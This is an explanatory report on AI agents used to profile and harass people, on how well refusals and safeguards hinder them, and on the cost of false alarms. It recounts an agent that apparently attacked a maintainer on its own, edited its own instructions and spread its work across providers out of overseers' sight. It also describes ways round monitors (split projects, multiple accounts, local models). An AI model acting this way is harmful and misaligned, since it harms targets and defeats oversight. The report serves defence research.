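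Most harassers would never hire an investigator, so their own time is a better measure of what an agent saves them. The volunteers' median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to produce a dossier like theirs. The agent's dossiers cost about $100 each. The 30 hours is a guess by the people profiled, and 12% of them doubted that even a professional could produce such a detailed dossier.

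If the estimate is roughly right, few people with a passing grudge would do the same work by hand, but a man fixated on one writer might willingly spend 30 hours on her. Time is a much greater obstacle for someone who wants to profile a thousand people, since doing that by hand would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work. Using the agent would cost about $100,000, and a group with that much money could probably also pay someone to build a system that doesn't refuse.

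The dossiers averaged 12,800 words and 12 photographs. Eighty-nine volunteers read theirs in full and answered a questionnaire. On average, they rated the accuracy 8.2 out of 10, and 27% thought the information could do serious harm. The agent had uncovered one volunteer's affair and another's home address, which he believed was nowhere online. About 50 volunteers didn't complete the review and might have answered differently.

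Nearly all of the 89 volunteers found at least one mistake in their dossiers. The researchers checked 20 volunteers' dossiers in detail and found that about 3% of the statements were false. The agent mistook a Facebook page for a family's cat for that of a volunteer's sister, and wrongly suggested that another volunteer had exaggerated his achievements. Mistakes like the second could give a harasser something new to use against his target, and other mistakes could direct him to the wrong person.

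One volunteer tried to mislead the agent by planting false details about himself online. The agent detected that somebody was deliberately obscuring the facts. The only decoy that had any effect, a fictional girlfriend, used up just 5% more of the agent's budget. This is weak evidence because it comes from one volunteer, but it suggests that people may find it hard to restore the lost protection themselves.

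### What the study implies about refusals

Neither the study's abstract nor the two news reports say how often the models refused. Any refusals evidently didn't stop the researchers from producing the dossiers, but the researchers were experts in this kind of work and had built their own agent. A harasser using a commercial product might have more trouble, since *Profiling for Pennies* found that the same model can refuse far more often in one setting than in another.

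After reading what the agent had found, 42% of the volunteers said AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people, and 14% said they should usually help. Paleka and colleagues want AI companies to treat intrusive investigations of ordinary people as a serious form of misuse, and to test models for it before release, as they do for hacking. They also argue that without legal limits, AI gives governments and others unprecedented power over people's speech and privacy.

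Several of the same researchers had already shown that AI could identify the people behind anonymous accounts, in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, February 2026). In one test, reported by Infobae, their system correctly identified 226 of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, at an estimated cost of $1 to $4 each. It ran on models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and iTnews' *AI can unmask online users for just a few dollars each* reports that the researchers found the models' safeguards insufficient to prevent this.

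*Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen's own summary of that research, says that refusals and usage monitoring can help but have significant limitations. Lermen thinks the most effective short-term measure is for websites to restrict access to their users' data, for example by limiting how much anyone can download. This would slow down the archivist as well as every tool that depends on the data, including tools that never refuse.

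### Doxxing tools made by harassers

A harasser who can't build such an agent may be able to use someone else's. Open Measures, which studies harmful activity online, investigated an anonymous imageboard (a forum built around pictures) whose users coordinate harassment and threats. According to SecurityLab's *Доксинг по кнопке и без опыта* (2026), Open Measures found completed reports on at least four private individuals and discussions of at least three AI doxxing tools that had appeared since October 2025.

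The makers built the tools around existing language models instead of training their own. One maker asked other users to report faults and suggest improvements, and they tried his tool on real targets. In March 2026, another maker claimed his tool could produce a full dossier from a single request with almost no human involvement. Open Measures also found mentions of the tools on a second forum and in a Discord channel.

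Neither SecurityLab nor Infobae reports that coding agents helped build the tools. Somebody may have used one, since many programmers now do, but these findings don't show that an agent failed to refuse. The reports also don't identify the language models inside the tools, so readers can't tell whether those models refused any of the requests.

The findings support the argument that refusals add little, because a harasser whom a commercial agent turns away may have a ready-made alternative. SecurityLab says that the tools let people without research skills collect this information. If so, even an impulsive, unskilled abuser who belonged to the right forum could get around a refusal, but many people who want to frighten a former partner or a colleague probably don't belong to one.

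Sharing also means that some refusals matter far more than others. A coding agent that refuses someone building a tool for a whole forum could prevent many profiles, while refusing one person who wants a single profile can prevent at most that one. But someone capable of building such a tool is also more likely to manage without the agent, or to know how to make the project look ordinary.

The finished tool still needs a language model each time it runs. If that model runs on a company's servers, the company can refuse the requests or close the account, even if another company's coding agent wrote the program. No company can do this if the model runs on the maker's own computer.

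Open Measures' figures are minimums, and they don't show how much doxxing has increased. Open Measures found four reports, but the forum's users were exposing people before these tools existed and might have exposed some of the four people anyway. Users also warned each other that the models made things up or mixed up different people.

### An attack that nobody may have ordered

In February 2026, a coding agent calling itself MJ Rathbun researched and publicly attacked the programmer Scott Shambaugh, possibly without anyone having asked it to. Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts, and had rejected a code change the agent submitted. According to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, he rejected it because Matplotlib requires human involvement in contributions, the task was meant for new programmers,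 and the code wasn't good enough.

The agent then went through Shambaugh's past contributions and published a post of about 1,100 words that accused him of hypocrisy and selfishness. It later published an apology. Shambaugh says about a quarter of online commenters took the agent's side, especially when they had seen its post instead of his reply.

The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model use a computer and online accounts with little supervision. Its operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh reports their explanation in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, The Shamblog. The operator said they had set up the agent as a social experiment, to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and that most of their messages to it were only a few words long, such as "respond how you want". The operator denied ordering the attack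 or reading the post before it appeared, and claimed to have told the agent afterwards only that it should act more professionally. The agent kept running for six days after publishing the post.

Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person posing as an agent wrote the post or had a chatbot write it. His reconstruction of the agent's activity, also on The Shamblog, shows that the post appeared eight hours into 59 hours of continuous work. He also thinks the research and writing happened too quickly for a person to have done them by hand.

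These facts are good evidence that software did the work, but weaker evidence that nobody ordered it. An operator could have sent one hostile instruction during those 59 hours and left the agent to do the rest. Shambaugh acknowledges that the operator can't be verified, had a reason to play down any involvement, and may have invented the whole account. The only independent record covers the agent's public activity on GitHub, where it submitted code, and not the operator's private messages.

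The operator also published the file of standing instructions that gave the agent its personality. The instructions were to have strong opinions and not to back down when right, but also not to mistreat people or leak private information. Shambaugh found no sign of jailbreaking, meaning wording designed to defeat a model's safety training. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had entered it.

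If the agent did act on its own, there was no harassing request for it to refuse. The operator had asked for harmless bug fixes, and the agent chose the attack in response to a setback. Training a model to refuse users who want to harass someone doesn't necessarily teach it to reject the same idea when it arises from its own work. Most of the refusal tests described so far wouldn't detect this problem, because they start with a harmful goal and measure whether the model goes along with it.

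The case also differs from harassment profiling in that the agent used Shambaugh's public record as a programmer, and he doesn't report that it exposed his address or other private details. But the agent did gather information about him to pressure him, and it published the result.

A person who had to approve the post before publication could have stopped it, no matter whose idea it was. But this operator had told the agent to reply to comments without asking first, so they might not have used such a check much.

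According to The Decoder, Shambaugh says that ChatGPT or Claude would refuse a request to write such an attack. That may be true of a direct request, but the agent may still have used a model with similar training. The operator reported switching between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Each company would then have only part of the record, so it would have trouble recognising a harassment campaign even if it monitored whole sessions.

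Safeguards also hindered the victim's own efforts to understand the attack. When Shambaugh asked several chatbots to research it, their safety filters often ended the conversation. Some of his readers suggested that people had posted text on the agent's pages that makes Claude stop responding, so Claude's filter may have been reacting to that text rather than to the subject of harassment.

### What freely available models change

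Anyone can download language models that have no effective refusals and run them on a personal computer. Shambaugh concludes that restraint by the major AI companies is important but can't protect people from agents that run on such models.

A company can't count every refusal as a profile prevented, because some of the people it turns away will get the work done elsewhere. These people probably include the most persistent and technically skilled harassers, who may also be among the most dangerous. Someone who is being stalked would be unwise to feel safer because commercial agents refuse to help the stalker.

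A commercial agent's refusal is still useful when a harasser can switch to his own model. He has to choose one, install it and connect it to the tools it needs, and he may need a more powerful computer. Some people will lose interest, and others will make mistakes that a better model would have avoided. These obstacles are smaller if somebody on a forum has already done the work, and they will probably shrink as the software improves.

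A company that hosts an agent can also monitor a user, close his account and keep records that might help an investigation, which the maker of a downloaded model can't do. If the hosted agent refuses, the user may move to a system where nobody is watching. That is a drawback, but building the profile just to keep watching him would harm the person he is targeting.

How much one company's refusal hinders a harasser also depends on what other companies do. Because Grok provided home addresses, other chatbots' refusals did less to stop people looking for them. If a harasser can try five services and one of them always helps, the other four refusals delay him only a little. If the fifth service also began to refuse, all five refusals would hinder him more, because he would have no easy alternative. A company that justifies helping on the grounds that a competitor already does is therefore partly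 responsible for keeping refusals ineffective.

None of these studies measures how many harassers give up after a refusal. Paleka and colleagues compared their agent with professionals, who have skills a casual abuser lacks. Researchers could come closer to measuring a refusal's effect by asking people without investigative experience to profile consenting volunteers within a fixed time. They would randomly assign each participant an agent that helps or one that refuses, and let everyone use any other tool they could find. The difference between the two groups' profiles would show how much the refusal hindered participants. Paid participants have no grudge, however, so the experiment would reveal more about skill than about persistence.

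## Which safeguards could detect a harmful purpose, and what do they cost?

A coding agent can refuse a harasser only if the agent, or a system monitoring it, recognises what the harasser is doing. Safeguards can check for a harmful purpose in the answer, the agent's next action, the whole session, the finished files or the account's history. Researchers have tested most of these safeguards against attacks on computers. One study that tested defences against profiling found that they almost never worked.

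### Training that judges the answer

OpenAI's older models learned to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows that a small change in wording can change that decision. OpenAI's o3 model answered a question about setting off pyrotechnics when it sounded like an engineering exercise, but refused a version that asked for the same details and sounded slightly more sinister.

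OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a method called safe completion, which concentrates on what the answer contains. The model learns to answer fully, to give general help that stays within the rules, or to decline and suggest an alternative. During training, each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the model's reward is:

r = h × s

As an example with invented scores, suppose a user asks for a stranger's home address. Supplying it is helpful but unsafe, so *h* = 1, *s* = 0 and the reward is 0. For a curt refusal, *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1, so the reward is 0.1. If the model declines and suggests a letter to the stranger's employer, the reward might be 0.6, so the model learns to respond that way.

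Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with o3 on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, including requests for private data. GPT-5's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. Because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways besides safety training, they also trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in that training. The version trained with safe completion again gave safer answers to dual-use prompts, but it did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Human reviewers, who judged only answers to prompts about wrongdoing, rated 90% of that version's answers safe and 87% of the other's.

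The remaining failures also tended to be less serious. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have done moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

These were chatbot answers, and most of the dual-use prompts concerned wrongdoing such as hacking, not privacy. For a profiling project, the method's value probably depends on what the user asks the agent to produce. A finished profile containing a private woman's address and daily routine is dangerous whoever requested it, so a model that judges its output could recognise the danger. A script that sorts posts by date looks harmless, so it would score close to 1 for both safety and helpfulness, and the training would reward the model for writing it.

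*ALTSTEER* (2026) tries to make refusals more useful without changing which requests a model refuses. It steers the model towards explaining its refusals and offering constructive alternatives. This could help an archivist whom an agent has wrongly turned away, but it wouldn't help the agent tell him from a harasser.

### Standing instructions

A company that builds a coding tool on someone else's model usually can't retrain the model, but it can write the model's instructions. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLSHIELD*, tested how much protection such instructions provide. They had a language model study known attacks, or recordings of agents that had failed to refuse, and write a security guide of up to 10,000 characters. The guide stayed in the agent's instructions throughout the session.

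The table shows how often the agents completed a harmful action, averaged over six models tested on harmful tasks from RedCode, a collection of requests to run damaging commands or write malware.

| Defence | Guide based on known attacks | Guide based on past failures |
|---|---|---|
| One guide for all 27 kinds of attack | 43.6% | 40.1% |
| One guide for each group of related attacks | 36.2% | 35.4% |
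| One guide for each kind of attack | 14.5% | 10.1% |

Without any defence, the rate was 67.4%. Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens requests, reduced it to 42.7%. The general guide based on known attacks did about as well without a second model. The guide also cut the average severity of the malware that agents wrote from 3.37 to 0.58 on a ten-point scale.

The guides for single kinds of attack worked much better, but a company can use one only if it knows in advance what kind of attack to expect, and the makers of a general coding agent rarely do. One model also distorts the averages. With the general guide based on past failures, GPT-oss-120B completed only 7.4% of the harmful actions, while the other five models averaged 46.7%. GPT-oss-120B refused just 0.1% of the requests, but it mostly failed at the actions it tried.

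The effect on legitimate work looks small. Wu and colleagues gave the models descriptions of 731 ordinary software tasks. With guides based on known attacks, the models refused at most 0.14% of the tasks on average for safety reasons. The highest refusal rate, 16.3%, came from one model with a guide based on past failures. But the tasks were routine engineering jobs, not dual-use ones, so the results don't show how often an archivist would be refused. The researchers also measured only refusals, so they can't say whether the guides made agents worse at finishing legitimate work.

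RedCode has no harassment tasks. When Wu and colleagues left one kind of attack out of the general guide, DeepSeek V3.2 still completed fewer attacks of that kind, 43.9% instead of 79.0%, so the guide gives some protection against attacks it doesn't cover. But these were all attacks on computers, which often share signs such as a dangerous command or a sensitive system file, and a profiling script may contain neither.

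A test on profiling gave a much worse result. In *Profiling for Pennies*, which measured how often AI systems refuse to profile people, Chen and colleagues also tried to defend against their own profiling system. They added standing instructions to refuse privacy-related tasks and tested four models at four stages of the process. The instructions blocked nothing in 15 of the 16 combinations. In the other, GPT-4o was blocked 6.88% of the time, but that figure may include badly formatted answers, which the researchers counted as successes for the defence.

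Chen and colleagues explain that each stage gave the model a procedural job instead of openly asking for details of someone's private life. Another finding by Wu and colleagues may help explain the failure. When they limited their guides to 2,000 characters, the guides contained mostly general safety advice, which stopped openly malicious requests for code but not harmful commands that looked like ordinary work. Longer instructions that list specific signs of profiling might therefore work better than a general rule about privacy, but nobody appears to have tested this.

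Standing instructions also offer protection only in tools where users can't edit them. Someone who uses a company's API to build a profiling system writes the instructions and can leave the warning out.

Chen and colleagues summarise their results for profiling without defences as more than 90% accuracy in under 10 minutes for less than $3 per person, but these figures combine different set-ups. The cost is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was 93% accurate but took about 21 minutes per person. GPT-4o was 92% accurate and took about five minutes. Human experts made no mistakes, but found only about 15 facts per person in 18 minutes, compared with Gemini's 96.

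Defenses that people could add to their own pages did no better. Chen and colleagues planted text on personal pages to distract the models or feed them false information, and it worked at most 0.23% of the time. They recommend that websites remove hidden data, such as locations, from the files they publish and stop linking people's profiles without permission, but they did not test how much either measure would help.

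### Checks on each action

Ding and colleagues found that Claude models almost always either refused at the first step of a task or did not refuse at all. Checking each action gives an agent more chances to notice a problem.

In *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on coding agents. They created about 2,200 requests that would enable harm to computer systems but contained no explicit sign of bad intent, and used several language models to confirm that each was harmful. They then gave the requests to nine agents in OpenHands, a framework for running coding agents.

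A guardrail that checked every step detected significantly more harmful cases than the agents refused based on the prompt alone, but it still missed what Xu and colleagues call a non-trivial fraction. They also had the models imagine the whole sequence of actions and its likely consequences before acting. This dry run achieved a meaningful part of the guardrail's improvement without running any code. The study's abstract gives no percentages for either gain, so they are hard to compare with results for other safeguards.

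A dry run could help with profiling if the agent imagined the finished collection and considered what somebody could do with it. But the harm from a profile is harder to simulate than the harm from a computer attack, much of which happens inside the machine. A profile's harm comes later, perhaps outside someone's house, and the agent can predict it only by guessing what the user wants. Xu and colleagues also found that safety varied widely from one area of computer security to another, so their results are weak evidence about harassment.

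Many checks on actions are designed to protect the user. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that examines the consequences of every command before it takes effect and blocks those that go beyond the user's task. The design assumes the user means no harm. Commands that collect a target's posts for a harasser would pass because he asked for those posts.

Agents that ask the user for confirmation have the same problem. *MirrorGuard* (2026) distinguishes refusing a harmful instruction from pausing for confirmation when an action could damage the system, breach security or be impossible to undo. Pausing works well when an agent is about to delete the user's own files, but a harasser asked to confirm that he wants to collect a woman's posts would say yes.

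### Watching the whole session

Guardrails that check one prompt or reply at a time can miss harm spread over several steps, a weakness that *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) also describes. Session-level monitoring addresses this weakness.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, compared monitors on about 6,200 artificial transcripts, some of which showed users dividing harmful projects into innocent-looking requests. They set each monitor's sensitivity so that it would flag no more than 10% of harmless sessions. A monitor given only the agent's current message caught 78% of the divided projects, while one given the whole conversation so far caught 96%.

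The guard models did much worse when Kothamasu and colleagues showed them each small task separately. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but both suggest that a monitor needs a project's history.

Pramod and colleagues also measured whether the warnings were timely, crediting a monitor only if its first flag came after the agent's first harmful commitment and before the user's goal was complete. The monitor that caught 96% of the projects met this condition in only 17%, usually because it flagged too soon. Telling a similar monitor to judge the agent's actions instead of the conversation's overall subject raised that to 43%. The best monitor reached 50%.

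The scoring counts early flags as failures because stopping work before anything harmful has happened is disruptive. For profiling, an early warning may be more valuable than this implies, since a harasser can use a profile long before it is complete. Its value depends on how the company responds, because asking an innocent user a question disrupts their work much less than interrupting the project.

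Monitors also flagged sessions about harmful subjects even when the agent did nothing wrong. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, most monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of sessions. Flagging these sessions could help find users who keep trying, but it also interrupts people whose requests the agent has already declined.

One language model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated all their tools, so real sessions may be harder to judge. Pramod and colleagues warn that good results on their benchmark don't show how well a monitor would work against someone trying to evade it. The divided projects are based on AgentHarm, which includes harassment, but the main results combine all kinds of harm.

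Someone can also avoid a session monitor by spreading a project over several accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built such an attack from computer-security tasks, and a standard monitor caught it only about 20% of the time. Their own monitor groups similar sessions from different users and has a language model examine a group only when enough suspicion has built up. It caught the attacks about 30% earlier than standard monitors and barely delayed 99% of user traffic. Its advantage shrank as the researchers added more innocent traffic.

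This method would add little against a man working from a single account. It might be more useful against the imageboard users whom Open Measures studied, if several of them investigated the same person. Brown and colleagues did not test this use. Many fans or journalists may also look into the same person at once.

### Reviewing files and acting against accounts

Artifact review can detect harm that nobody mentioned in the conversation. Steinberg and Gal told a small model to look for security flaws, and it caught 88.4% of the vulnerable programs but also rejected 4.6% of ordinary code changes. A profiling script contains no such flaw, so a reviewer would have to examine the data it collects.

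A reviewer could flag files that combine details such as where a writer's children go to school and when she goes for her morning run, whatever the program that gathered them looks like. This might work because a harasser and an archivist don't always want the same data, and an archive of her essays doesn't need those details. The proposal is untested. It would miss scripts that the user runs later on his own computer, and it wouldn't help a writer whose essays themselves reveal where she lives.

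Judging an account on several sessions makes a company less dependent on any one flag. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 4.6% of legitimate sessions, and the company investigates only accounts with at least three flags in ten sessions. If the errors were independent, fewer than 1% of legitimate users would be investigated. But an archivist who does similar work every week will probably be flagged repeatedly for the same reason. Waiting for more flags therefore mainly protects people whom the monitor flagged by chance.

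### What false alarms cost

Harmful sessions are probably rare, so nearly all of a detector's alarms can be false even if its error rate is low. Suppose 100 of every 1,000,000 sessions are harmful (an invented figure) and a detector has the same error rates as Steinberg and Gal's reviewer.

| | Harmful sessions | Legitimate sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | about 88 | about 46,000 |
| Not flagged | about 12 | about 953,900 |
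| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

Only about one flag in 520 would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one in 11,300 legitimate sessions while still catching as many harmful ones. A detector at the 10% limit that Pramod and colleagues set would wrongly flag about 100,000 sessions.

The calculation probably flatters a profiling detector, since a defect in code is usually easier to find than a purpose.

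A very low false-alarm rate is also hard to establish, because it takes a large test. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Uber uses to protect its employees' agents from attacks and password leaks. The system raised no false alarms on 260 harmless test tasks and caught 67% of 42 attacks. But a detector that wrongly flags 1.1% of harmless tasks would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 260 of them, and it would wrongly flag about 11,000 of every million harmless sessions.

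### Questions and second checks

Refusing everyone whom the detector in the example flagged would be worthwhile only if helping one harasser did at least 520 times as much harm as refusing one legitimate user. Asking flagged users a question instead would do legitimate users much less harm. Suppose that answering it does a legitimate user one-hundredth as much harm as a refusal, and that it stops only one harasser in ten because the others lie. Asking would then be worthwhile if helping one harasser did at least 52 times as much harm as refusing one legitimate user.

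These numbers are also invented, but they show that a question can be worth asking even if it doesn't stop most harassers. Some who are acting on impulse may give up when they have to explain themselves. Others will contradict their files or a later request, which gives the agent better evidence. No study of coding agents appears to have measured how harassers respond to such questions.

A second check can reduce false alarms before anyone has to answer a question. Uber's system screens every event with a quick, inexpensive prompt, then sends suspicious ones to a more capable agent that can read the source code and consult company policies. If the example detector's flags went through a second check with the same error rates, and the two checks made independent mistakes, about 78 harmful sessions and 2,100 legitimate ones would remain flagged. At ten minutes each, a person would need about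 370 hours to review them, compared with 7,700 hours for the original flags.

Two language models reading the same script are unlikely to make independent mistakes, so a second check helps most if it uses different evidence, such as the user's answer to a question or the earlier steps of the project. But the second check misses about ten of the harmful sessions that the first one caught.

Developers will have no reason to train agents to give these intermediate responses unless researchers score them properly. *AgentGuard* (2026) counts asking for clarification or offering a safe substitute as a correct response to a harmful step when the situation requires it. It also counts an agent as over-refusing if it abandons legitimate work that it could have continued after blocking the harmful part. By that standard, an agent that declined to add an author's home address to an archive should still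 finish the rest. By contrast, Wu and colleagues' guides forbid agents to turn a harmful request into a safe one. They reasoned that even a cleaned-up version of a destructive command can demonstrate a dangerous capability, an argument that applies better to malware than to a list of essays.

### Legitimate work that looks suspicious

Several kinds of legitimate work involve collecting information about a named person without asking permission. A journalist may compare years of a politician's statements. A security researcher may try to find out who runs an account that sends fraudulent emails. Neither can easily warn the subject first.

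Someone investigating abuse may look more like a harasser than the abuser does. A woman whose former partner is threatening her might ask an agent to collect his messages, sort them by date and match them to the days when he appeared outside her office. Her project names a private individual, tracks his movements and contains a lot of hostile language. She may be frightened, angry and determined to keep the project from him. If the agent refuses, she will find it harder to prepare evidence for the police or a court, while her former partner's request for her essays might be accepted because it is polite.

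A strict rule would also remove a benefit of self-audits, which show people pages about themselves that they may want deleted. Chen and colleagues profiled 30 volunteers from varied backgrounds and showed them the results. Three-quarters found information that someone had published without their consent. The researchers helped some of them use the results to request deletion, and got the original pages and copies removed.

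Tests of ordinary programming will miss this kind of over-refusal. Researchers need harmless projects that closely resemble harassment, including abuse investigations and audits, and they should report results for each kind separately. An agent could refuse almost every victim collecting evidence and still have a low average refusal rate, because such people make up a tiny share of users.

### What monitoring reveals about users

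Pramod and colleagues describe monitors as a form of surveillance over users and treat false alarms as an ethical problem. Uber's system, for example, records what users ask, the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results, and what software is installed. It had spread to more than 7,200 computers and was processing over 10,000 agent sessions a day. Li and colleagues argue that security staff need all of this information to understand why an agent did something. A journalist using a commercial agent at home would have more reason to object to such monitoring than an Uber employee using the company's system.

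False alarms add to the intrusion. If staff read every flagged session in the example, they would read the private work of about 46,000 innocent people to find 88 harmful projects. Some of those sessions could contain a reporter's sources or a victim's new address.

To detect profiling, a company would need to record whom its users are investigating, so that it could recognise when several requests concern the same private individual. This record would create a new risk, because a leak could expose both the people under investigation and those investigating them. The company could reduce this risk by storing only encoded names, deleting them after a few days and letting staff read a session only after a second automatic check. These are untested suggestions, and deleting records quickly would make it harder to detect a harasser who works slowly.

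### Signals specific to profiling

A detector designed for harassment could look for signs that general security tools don't check for. The most obvious is a named target who is not a public figure. A name alone is weak evidence, but its presence is more worrying if the project also gathers details that make the person easier to find or frighten, such as their address, relatives or daily movements.

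Evident hostility is another sign, but a monitor has to identify who is being hostile. Insults in a user's notes about the target point towards harassment, while threats from the target to the user suggest that the user may be the victim. A classifier that only counts hostile words would confuse the two. Claude had the opposite problem in Ding and colleagues' tests, when it passed on insults.

Other signs might include trying to hide the data collection from the person it concerns, or to continue it after she has blocked the user. Each sign also has innocent explanations, and apparently nobody has measured how often any of them occurs in harassers' projects compared with legitimate ones, so a developer can't tell how much suspicion a sign deserves. Chen and colleagues suggest that AI companies filter for repeated profiling activity, but they did not build or test such a filter.

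An agent that notices these signs could ask whether the person being profiled has consented, what the data is for and who will see it. Someone auditing her own online presence could sign in to her account as proof, and an archivist could show an agreement with the author. Journalists and abuse victims usually can't produce consent, so the agent shouldn't automatically refuse when consent is missing. It might instead help with a narrower task, such as preserving threatening messages the user received, without searching for the sender's new address.

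The agent could also build the safer version by default. When asked to archive an author's posts, it could leave out location data and replies from her family unless the user explains why he needs them. A harasser could invent a reason, or change the script himself if he knew how. But an archivist would lose almost nothing, and if a harasser asked the agent to add the missing details, his request would no longer look the same as the archivist's. Researchers could test this by giving agents matched projects from both kinds of user and comparing what each user gets.
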